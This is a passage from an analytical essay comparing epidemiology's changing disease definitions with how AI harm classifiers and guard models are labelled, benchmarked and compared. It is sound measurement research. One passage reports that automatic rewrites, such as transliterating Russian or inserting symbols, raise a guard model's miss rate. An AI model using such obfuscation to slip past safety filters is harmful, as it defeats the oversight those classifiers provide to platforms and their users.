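| Prevalence at 6 months, lowest to highest | 14.2% to 21.9% | 14.6% to 23.3% |

When Wisk and colleagues applied the definitions to the same patients, the highest three-month estimate was only 1.4 times the lowest, whereas the published figures differed by a factor of 18. Most of that difference therefore seems to come from who took part in each study and how researchers questioned them. But the comparison also made the definitions more alike than they are. One of the original studies gave points for each symptom and required a total of at least 12, while Wisk and colleagues counted anyone with one matching symptom. The factor of 1.4 therefore mostly reflects which symptoms were on each list.

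People who tested negative met the definitions about as often as people who tested positive, which is harder to explain away. Some of those who tested negative may have had COVID that the test missed, and other infections can cause lasting symptoms. But symptom lists that include tiredness and diarrhea will also pick up many people who are unwell for unrelated reasons.

Wisk and colleagues had no laboratory test to compare the definitions against, so they used patients' own opinion of whether they had ever had long COVID. At three months, the five definitions identified 54% to 66% of those who said yes and excluded 71% to 81% of those who said no. The patients' opinion isn't a firm standard, since 23% of those who had tested negative for COVID said yes, compared with 29% of those who had tested positive.

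Pooling more studies doesn't solve the problem. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Global prevalence of post-COVID-19 condition (Long COVID)*, combined 27 estimates made under various definitions into an average prevalence of 30.8%. Its prediction interval for a new, similar study is 14.0% to 54.8%.

### Why a blood marker might not settle it

Researchers are still looking for a test. *Uncovering the genetic architecture of ME/CFS* (Worthey, 2025) reports that ME/CFS had no validated biological marker in December 2025. *Treg and Oxidative Stress Biomarker Profiles* (Nikolova, 2026) reports that a model using a set of blood measurements would score a randomly chosen ME/CFS patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy person about 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For long COVID, the figure was 73% with one statistical model and 58% with another.

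Researchers can't yet use even a strong result like the one for ME/CFS to choose between definitions. They have to start with patients doctors have already diagnosed from symptoms, so a marker that fits those patients may simply reproduce the definition the doctors used. It is also easier to tell patients from healthy people than from people with depression, and the definitions disagree over the second distinction. A marker would be more convincing if it pointed to a cause or predicted which patients respond to a treatment.

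The diabetes researchers could compare their two tests by counting deaths. Chronic fatigue syndrome has no equally clear outcome, and disability can't be used because reduced activity is already part of the definition. Agreement among experts would at least make studies comparable, and *International experts publish consensus framework to standardize ME/CFS* (2026) describes a recent attempt to reach it. But experts can agree on a definition that combines two different illnesses. Double coding can't show whether a definition is correct either, because it shows which patients change category but not which category they belong in.

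### Harm categories with and without a firm core

Some kinds of harm have facts behind them that could settle a dispute, much as a bacterial culture settles a case of listeriosis. Others are closer to chronic fatigue syndrome:

| Category | What could settle a disputed item | What remains a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | Whether the image shows a real child being abused | Whether drawings, stories and AI-generated images count |
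| Harmful medical advice | Whether people who follow it come to harm | How much risk is acceptable, and whether a warning is enough |
| False political claims | Whether the claim is false | Which false claims are serious enough to count |
| Hate speech | Very little besides people's judgement | Which groups it covers, and whether jokes and quotations count |

Child sexual abuse material has the most widely agreed core definition because most countries outlaw photographs and videos of real abuse, though they differ on borderline material. A moderator may misjudge someone's age, but investigators can sometimes find out the person's actual age. Medical advice resembles diabetes in that an outcome exists, but AI developers rarely see it.

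With hate speech, people's backgrounds can affect the reference label. The French annotators in Sabadin and colleagues' test, for example, rejected most of the "harmless" labels. That much disagreement is unlikely to come from carelessness. The annotators may have used a different standard from the people who wrote the test, or the messages may have read differently in French.

When groups have different standards, the choice of annotators can decide the label. Suppose 70% of people in a targeted group find a message hateful, compared with 20% of everyone else. A majority of three random annotators from outside the group would label it hateful about 10% of the time. That rises to 26% with one annotator from the group and two from outside, and to 78% with all three from the group. Hiring more annotators in the same mix makes the label more consistent, but it can't show which mix is right.

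Health surveys have a similar problem when they ask one person about another. In the Georgia survey, 35% of the people whom a household member had described as being well did not describe themselves that way. Most researchers would trust the person with the symptoms. With hate speech, it's less clear whether the targets' judgement should count for more, because a platform's rule also limits what other people may say.

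### Measuring harm or testing compliance

Researchers who study measurement argue that a score means little until its creators have stated the concept they want to measure and shown that their method captures it, a property called construct validity. Wallach and colleagues distinguish the concept, its written definition and the instrument. A measure can therefore go wrong if the definition doesn't match the concept or the instrument doesn't match the definition. A valid measure should cover the whole concept, agree with other good measures of it, and give low scores to things that merely resemble it. Jason and colleagues tested the last of these when they gave the questionnaires to people with depression. The equivalent test for a hate speech classifier would use angry but harmless messages.

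Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, shows that accurate labels can still measure the wrong thing. In the 1990s, researchers trained programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could decide whom to admit to hospital. One program learned that asthma lowered the risk, because doctors had been giving patients with asthma extra care, often in intensive care units. The labels correctly recorded who died under the care they got, but doctors wanted to know who would die if everyone got the same care. Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias.

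A platform could make the same mistake by training a classifier to predict which posts draw complaints. If moderators remove the worst posts within minutes, few people see them and few complain, so the classifier might rate them as mild even if the complaint records are accurate.

Tal suggests a remedy from the science of measurement. The official definition of a second describes a cesium atom free of outside disturbance, which no laboratory can achieve. Physicists therefore estimate how far each atomic clock departs from the definition and include that error when they calibrate other clocks. Harm researchers could likewise estimate how far a set of labels departs from the concept being labeled, instead of treating those labels as the truth. But physicists have an agreed definition and a theory that predicts how heat or magnetism will affect a clock. Nobody has either for hate speech, so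 the remedy would work better for medical advice than for hate speech.

A company can test whether its classifier follows its policy without having a theory of hate. Developers of policy-following classifiers mostly take this approach, and *CourtGuard* does too when it relabels benchmarks under its own policy without calling the original labels wrong. The approach is sound for testing compliance, provided that the company also specifies how people should apply the policy. The 1994 definition of chronic fatigue syndrome was also a stated policy, but the CDC's two ways of applying it disagreed about 42 of the 86 Georgians whom at least one of them counted as cases.

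The two views allow different conclusions from the same results. Suppose testers take 1,000 responses from each of two chatbots and label them under three hate speech policies:

| Policy | Chatbot 1 | Chatbot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 60 hateful | 40 hateful |
| Moderate | 25 hateful | 20 hateful |
| Narrow | 5 hateful | 8 hateful |

If a stated policy is enough, the testers can report that chatbot 2 complies better with the broad and moderate policies and chatbot 1 with the narrow one. A buyer can then look up the policy closest to their own. On the measurement view, the testers can't say which chatbot is more hateful until they have evidence that one policy captures hatefulness better than the others. If chatbot 2 had fewer hateful responses under all three policies, they could reasonably prefer it without that evidence, as long as the policies covered the definitions that people seriously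 defend.

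## What the cases share and where the comparison with disease fails

Researchers could compare the definitions of chronic fatigue syndrome but had no way to choose between them. The remedies for the other cases had limits too:

| Case | What changed or differed | What stayed fixed | Remedy | What it needed | What it could not repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard models on FlexBench | Threshold for harm | 4,000 prompts and responses | Relabelling at three levels of strictness | A severity label for each item | Subjects the labels leave out |
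| AIDS, 1993 | New criteria | The old criteria | Counting by criterion met | A record of each criterion | Illnesses that clinics no longer reported |
| COVID-19 in China, 2020 | Several definitions in seven weeks | An assumed growth curve | Modelling the earlier counts | Daily totals and steady growth | The mixing of wider definitions with more testing |
| Causes of death, 1999 | Categories and coding rules | The deaths of 1996 | Double coding | Both codes for each death | Later changes in how doctors fill in certificates |
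| Diabetes, 1997 | The preferred blood test | The people tested | Following them until death | Both tests and years of records | The trade-off between accuracy and cost |
| Hospital diagnoses, 2015 | The set of codes | The old coded records | A crosswalk | Written definitions of the codes | Detail that the old codes lacked |
| Pinterest | The labelling model and its errors | The policy in force that day | Correction for error | Human labels on a random sample | Differences between policies |
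| Sepsis, 2009–2014 | Hospitals' coding habits | One written rule | Running the rule on old records | Stored treatments and test results | Tests that doctors never ordered |
| Vaccine reactions | Definitions in different studies | One shared definition | Levels of certainty | Agreement among experts | Reactions that nobody reported |
| Chronic fatigue syndrome | How researchers applied one definition | The people examined | Applying both methods to them | Answers to both sets of questions | Doubt about who has the illness |

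### One definition, or the same items under two

Two counts are comparable only if they use the same definition. The sepsis researchers applied one rule to every year's records. If an old count used a different definition, someone has to classify the same items under both, as American statisticians did with the deaths of 1996, or estimate the missing labels with a model, like the one for COVID-19 in China. A crosswalk alone provides neither the double classification nor the estimates, so it can't convert a rate.

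Putting different scores on one scale doesn't make them comparable either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) rescales ten language models' results on seven indicators, including privacy and resistance to attack, so that higher is always better. It warns that this doesn't make the underlying tests equivalent. Thirteen of the 70 results are estimates.

### Proposals for an "AI epidemiology"

Mengesha and colleagues argue that epidemiology's core principles, including standardized case definitions, "translate directly" to their method for monitoring AI incidents. The method starts with a question in a fixed form, which asks how many harmful events occur in a stated period among a stated group with a stated exposure. These terms work much like the limits of person, place and time in an outbreak investigation. Two teams that use the same question are at least trying to count the same thing.

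Applying the question is harder. In a study of chatbots and self-harm, a language model matched 12 entries for 2025 to the question, but three of them were reports of safety tests, not of users seeking support. A standard definition therefore still needs checks on how people or models apply it, as it does in medicine.

*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes a broader system for professions such as medicine and finance. Each use of AI would be recorded on a standard form with eight fields, including the task, the AI's recommendation, its reasons, and whether the human expert overrode the recommendation. A language model would also score how well the recommendation fits the relevant policy and evidence. The paper cites cholesterol testing as a precedent. Early tests were too inaccurate for researchers to compare populations, and a CDC program fixed this by giving more than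 500 laboratories a common reference method.

Tempest-Walters also points out that the language model used for scoring is the same kind of system as the one it scores, so both may make the same mistakes. This is an important difference from epidemiology, where a cholesterol test, for example, has no such connection to the patient. Choosing a scoring model from another family helps, but models from different companies may still share some mistakes.

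A common written definition is therefore as useful for AI as for disease. But epidemiologists' remedies have other requirements, and seven differences between disease and AI harm make some of them hard to meet.

### Somebody chooses the test items

Health departments try to count the cases in a population, while developers usually test classifiers on items that somebody wrote or selected. Ghosh and colleagues describe the written standard for AILuminate, MLCommons' chatbot safety test. The standard sets out the hazards and types of user the prompts should cover, so the number of prompts about each hazard reflects the test's design rather than how often people ask about that hazard.

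A comparability ratio from a test set is a poor guide to real traffic because it depends on the mix of topics. Suppose a test set contains 200 responses about weapons and 50 about medicine that are harmful under definition A. Definition B includes the same 200 about weapons but 150 about medicine, so the ratio of B to A is 350 to 250, or 1.4. In a chatbot's real traffic, 20 responses about weapons and 80 about medicine might be harmful under A. If B again includes the same number about weapons and three times as many about medicine, its total is 260 and the ratio is 2.6.

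Calculating a separate ratio for each category, as in this example, solves the problem if the test items in each category resemble real ones. A random sample of traffic is safer, and Pinterest already draws one every day.

Disease surveillance doesn't capture everything either. The sepsis count depended on which patients had blood cultures. Abraham and colleagues similarly treat the news reports in the AI Incident Database as evidence of reporting patterns, not of true incident rates. The difference between test items and surveillance data is therefore partly one of degree.

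### Classifiers learn the definition they are tested on

A glucose test gives the same reading whatever threshold WHO adopts, but developers often train a classifier under the same definition they use to test it. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model for the gaming platform Roblox. The model's training data included examples that language models had generated from Roblox's own policy.

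On Roblox's own test, Roblox's model had an F1 of 79.6%, while six other models scored between 3.5% and 66.3%. Because 892 of the 2,872 test items are violations, flagging everything would score 47%, which is higher than the scores of four of the six other models. The test includes categories that few general harm taxonomies cover, such as directing users off the platform. On the OpenAI Moderation test, which defines harm differently, Roblox's model scored 70.3%, the lowest of the seven.

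Without the generated examples, the model's score on Roblox's test fell to 20.3%. Part of that drop may come from having less training data, since the generated examples were 45% of it. But the model's score on OpenAI Moderation fell by only 21 points, compared with 59 on Roblox's test, so learning Roblox's definition probably explains much of the difference.

A developer's own tests can also affect a ranking of many models. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, compared their guard model with 34 others on 19 groups of benchmarks. Their model ranked third overall, but fifth without the three groups they had created.

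The best response is to score every classifier under every definition, as in the bridging example with classifiers X and Y, to show any advantage a classifier has under its own definition. Giving a model the right policy at run time may not be enough if it was trained on a different one, as Majumdar and colleagues found when they gave Llama Guard Bluesky's policy.

### People adapt to filters, and hospitals adapt to payments

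People who want to get past a filter change what they write, whereas measles symptoms stay the same when a health department revises its case definition. In Oblakov and colleagues' tests of Russian requests, Qwen3Guard-8B missed 8% of harmful requests in their original form and 15% after automatic changes such as writing the Russian in Latin letters or inserting symbols. The tests used only changes chosen in advance, so they don't include people who keep trying until something works.

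A classifier's sensitivity can fall soon after its developer measures it. A platform that keeps using the old figure to correct its measured rate of harm will then underestimate the true rate.

Health care has a similar problem, because hospitals and nursing facilities can change how they record diagnoses when payment depends on them. In *Too Sick to be True?*, Amaravadi, Prusynski and colleagues (2026) studied a new payment system in Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people. From October 2019, Medicare paid skilled nursing facilities according to patients' diagnoses and needs instead of the amount of therapy they received. It finalized the rules a year earlier, giving facilities time to prepare.

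The researchers examined 4.9 million cases in which a patient moved from a hospital to a nursing facility within three days. The hospital recorded the patient's diagnoses first, and the nursing facility then recorded its own list. The new payment rules didn't apply to the hospital. If nursing facilities' lists changed suddenly and hospitals' lists didn't, that would suggest a change in coding rather than in patients' health.

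After Medicare finalized the rules, nursing facilities recorded an extra 0.83 diagnoses per patient relative to the hospitals, an increase of 7.1%. The chance that they recorded obesity rose by 7.3 percentage points, and the chance that they recorded weight loss by 9.8. For-profit facilities increased their diagnoses more than others did. A simple before-and-after comparison would have exaggerated the effect, because the average number of diagnoses rose from 11.7 to 14.5, partly for reasons that also affected hospitals.

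Some facilities may have exaggerated, while others may have begun to record real conditions they had previously left out. The study can't separate the two. Evidence from hospitals is weaker. *Economic incentives and diagnostic coding in a public health care system* found that hospitals coded more patients as complicated where doing so paid more, but found no change in coding when the payments changed over time. *Predicting diagnostic coding in hospitals* found only a very small link after accounting for patients' other characteristics.

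The nursing facility study also suggests comparing an AI company's labels with those of someone who gains nothing from the result. An outside team could label a random sample of a platform's posts, including those the filter passed. This would help detect users who have learned to evade the filter and a company that has begun to label more leniently.

### Published test items can enter training data

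Publishing the double-coded death records of 1996 couldn't change the deaths they recorded, but a published set of harmful prompts can end up in a classifier's training data and raise its score.

The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai legal benchmark, cites GSM1k, a private counterpart to a public set of arithmetic problems. Several families of models did up to 13% worse on the private problems. But *GIM* (2026) compared 47 model configurations on public and private items and found almost the same ability scores on both, with a correlation of about 0.97.

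Oblakov and colleagues found that their own guard model's training data overlapped with 21.3% of the Aegis 2.0 test prompts, even though they had tried to remove such overlaps. Excluding the exact matches left the model's F1 at 0.823, and a much stricter exclusion lowered it only to 0.809. Their search couldn't detect translated prompts, so some overlap may remain.

A classifier can also do better on test items from familiar datasets, even if it hasn't seen those exact items. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts in 18 datasets. The classifiers were 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points more likely to score a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one when the test items came from the same datasets as the training items than when Fomin held out a whole dataset for testing.

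One likely reason is that each dataset has a recognizable style. Another classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognizing the source was enough to get the label right. But the gap remained when Fomin looked only at datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

*NitiBench+* keeps 672 questions in reserve to replace its test questions if they leak. It also tests models on two separate sets of questions and compares the scores. Among 13 models, the two scores differed by at most 0.16 points, so a large gap would suggest that a new model had trained on one of the sets.

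*LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out, however, that outsiders can't easily check a closed test. Keeping the test closed also doesn't stop developers from trying many versions in private and publishing only the best result.

If the items in a bridging study leak, only the classifiers' scores become unreliable, because a classifier may have memorized the items. The comparability ratio stays the same because it comes from people's labels. Researchers could therefore publish the policies and the table of counts but keep the items private.

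### Nobody can order developers to label items twice

The statisticians who recoded the deaths of 1996 already had the death certificates, but AI companies hold their own records, and outsiders have little power to make them label those records under a second definition. According to Mengesha and colleagues, only the EU and California had laws in force by May 2026 that required reports of AI incidents, with a New York law due to follow in 2027. These laws cover few companies or few kinds of incident, and they don't require double labelling.

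But governments can require common reporting. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) states that people can now easily compare the number of moderation decisions across platforms in areas such as scams and the protection of minors.

That seems too optimistic for the first round of reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found problems with the data from all eight large social media platforms it examined. For example, YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. TikTok sent no decisions to the EU's public database on 36 days of a six-month period.

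The platforms sent 630 million decisions to the database in that period. Each record describes the decision but doesn't identify the content, so outside researchers can't relabel the content themselves. They can compare how many decisions platforms reported in each category, but they can't tell whether the platforms would have made the same decisions about the same posts.

China has gone further by setting a single list of risks. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect that November, lists 31 risks for generative AI services. At least 90% of the content sampled from a model must contain none of them. A second person must also approve each label in the safety training data. But the standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology write that it is unclear how enforceable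 the stricter measures are.

Legal power isn't always necessary to get a definition adopted. Researchers use the Brighton definitions though they have no general duty to. Large customers could get AI developers to use their definition by refusing to buy a classifier unless its developer provides scores under that definition.

### Researchers seldom follow harm to an outcome

The diabetes researchers could count deaths, but AI researchers usually have only the text of a conversation. Tempest-Walters tested the proposed scoring system on treatment plans that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of rheumatologists wrote for 19 fictional patients. Google's Gemini scored every plan twice and was fairly consistent, giving the same score for fit with policy 84% of the time.

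Consistency didn't show whose plans were better. Gemini gave the board the highest average score for following medical guidelines but gave GPT-4 the highest for evidence, at 2.11 out of 3 compared with the board's 1.95. Tempest-Walters attributes the board's lower evidence score partly to the specialists' use of evidence that wasn't in the guideline Gemini was given. Only real patients' outcomes could show which plans worked best, and the proposal leaves that for later research.

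*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that health studies should routinely measure people's exposure to AI, as they already do for diet and screen time. Researchers could then look for links with later illness or injury. But they would need better data on what people saw, and companies still don't share those records.

Some harms would be easier to track than others. Fraud can leave a bank record and dangerous medical advice can lead to a hospital visit, but hateful messages may leave no such trace. Some diseases, such as chronic fatigue syndrome, also lack a clear outcome.

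### Companies may differ on purpose

Two health departments that count measles differently usually still want to count the same disease, whereas two companies may disagree about what they want to allow. Nandwana and colleagues give the example of dating content, which may suit a product for adults but not one for children. Oblakov and colleagues call the boundary in areas such as politics and religion "a product decision". If every company had to enforce the same definition, many would have to ban content their users reasonably want or allow content their users don't want.

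AI developers can compare their harm classifiers even if they enforce different rules. Each could follow its own policy and publish a second set of results under a shared definition, as with the Brighton definitions.

A company can also narrow its definition to improve its figures if customers or regulators reward low rates of harm, much as nursing facilities may have increased their payments by adding diagnoses. The second set of results, under a shared definition, would show whether the amount of harm had changed too. But somebody has to write that definition, which for contested categories such as hate speech also means choosing what to count.

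### Where AI has the advantage

Comparing definitions is easier for AI harms than for diseases in several ways. A company that stored its chatbot's conversations can label them again under any policy that depends only on the text, whereas a hospital can't go back to 2009 and take a blood culture from a patient who never had one. Language models have made relabeling fairly cheap.

Researchers can also rerun old classifiers on new data and new classifiers on old data. Oblakov and colleagues ran all 35 guard models on the same benchmarks, and their own model needed about 77,600 requests. At the median speeds they measured, sending that many requests one at a time would take about 20 minutes with the fastest of the 15 models in their main comparison and about five hours with the slowest. Testers can send identical prompts to two chatbots, whereas epidemiologists can't compare two countries using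 the same patients.

Rerunning a classifier doesn't always reproduce its labels. When Oblakov and colleagues ran their model through two testing programs, its precision on the same 945 responses was 69% in one and 57% in the other. Only about 61 of the responses were harmful, so 15 extra false alarms had a large effect. A company should therefore store the testing software and settings as well as the model.

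These advantages mostly belong to whoever holds the content. Pinterest keeps its samples for a limited time, and some companies may have to delete conversations to protect privacy. A small labelled sample, stored with users' consent, could still make a comparison possible after the rest is deleted.

### Which remedies carry over

| Remedy | Does it carry over? | Reason or necessary change |
|---|---|---|
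| Recording every criterion met and the policy version | Yes | Software can store both with each label |
| Double coding a random sample of a company's own traffic | Yes | The company already has the content |
| Running one written rule on stored records | Yes | People should check a sample from each source |
| Crosswalks | Yes | As in medicine, they match categories but can't convert rates |
| A bridging set shared by several companies | With changes | Keep the items private, and score each classifier under every definition |
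| Correcting for classifier error | With changes | Measure the error rates often, and separately for each language |
| Common definitions and levels of certainty | With changes | Let companies keep their own policies, and have outsiders check some labels |
| Applying one comparability ratio to everyone | No | Platforms have very different users and content |
| Modelling old counts from the shape of a curve | No | Harmful posts don't follow a predictable pattern |
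| Choosing a definition by its outcomes | Not for most harms | Developers rarely learn what happened to the people involved |

Wisconsin could use a national comparability ratio because its death certificates were similar to those elsewhere in the country, though the ratio for Alzheimer's disease still worked badly. A gaming platform for children and a professional network have much less in common, so each needs its own bridging sample.

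Crosswalks become more useful if companies plan for later changes. Under Tempest-Walters' proposal, companies would record which old category each new one came from. If a platform split "abuse" into "harassment" and "hate speech", it could add the two counts together to continue the old series. This works only if the new categories cover no posts that were classed as harmless under the old policy.

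A crosswalk also needs a way to show that a product has no matching category. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which describes a multilingual moderation model, maps the categories of seven guardrails to a single list. Its results by category include dashes as well as scores. A dash is better than a zero for a harm that a product was never meant to detect, because a zero would look like a failure and lower the product's average.
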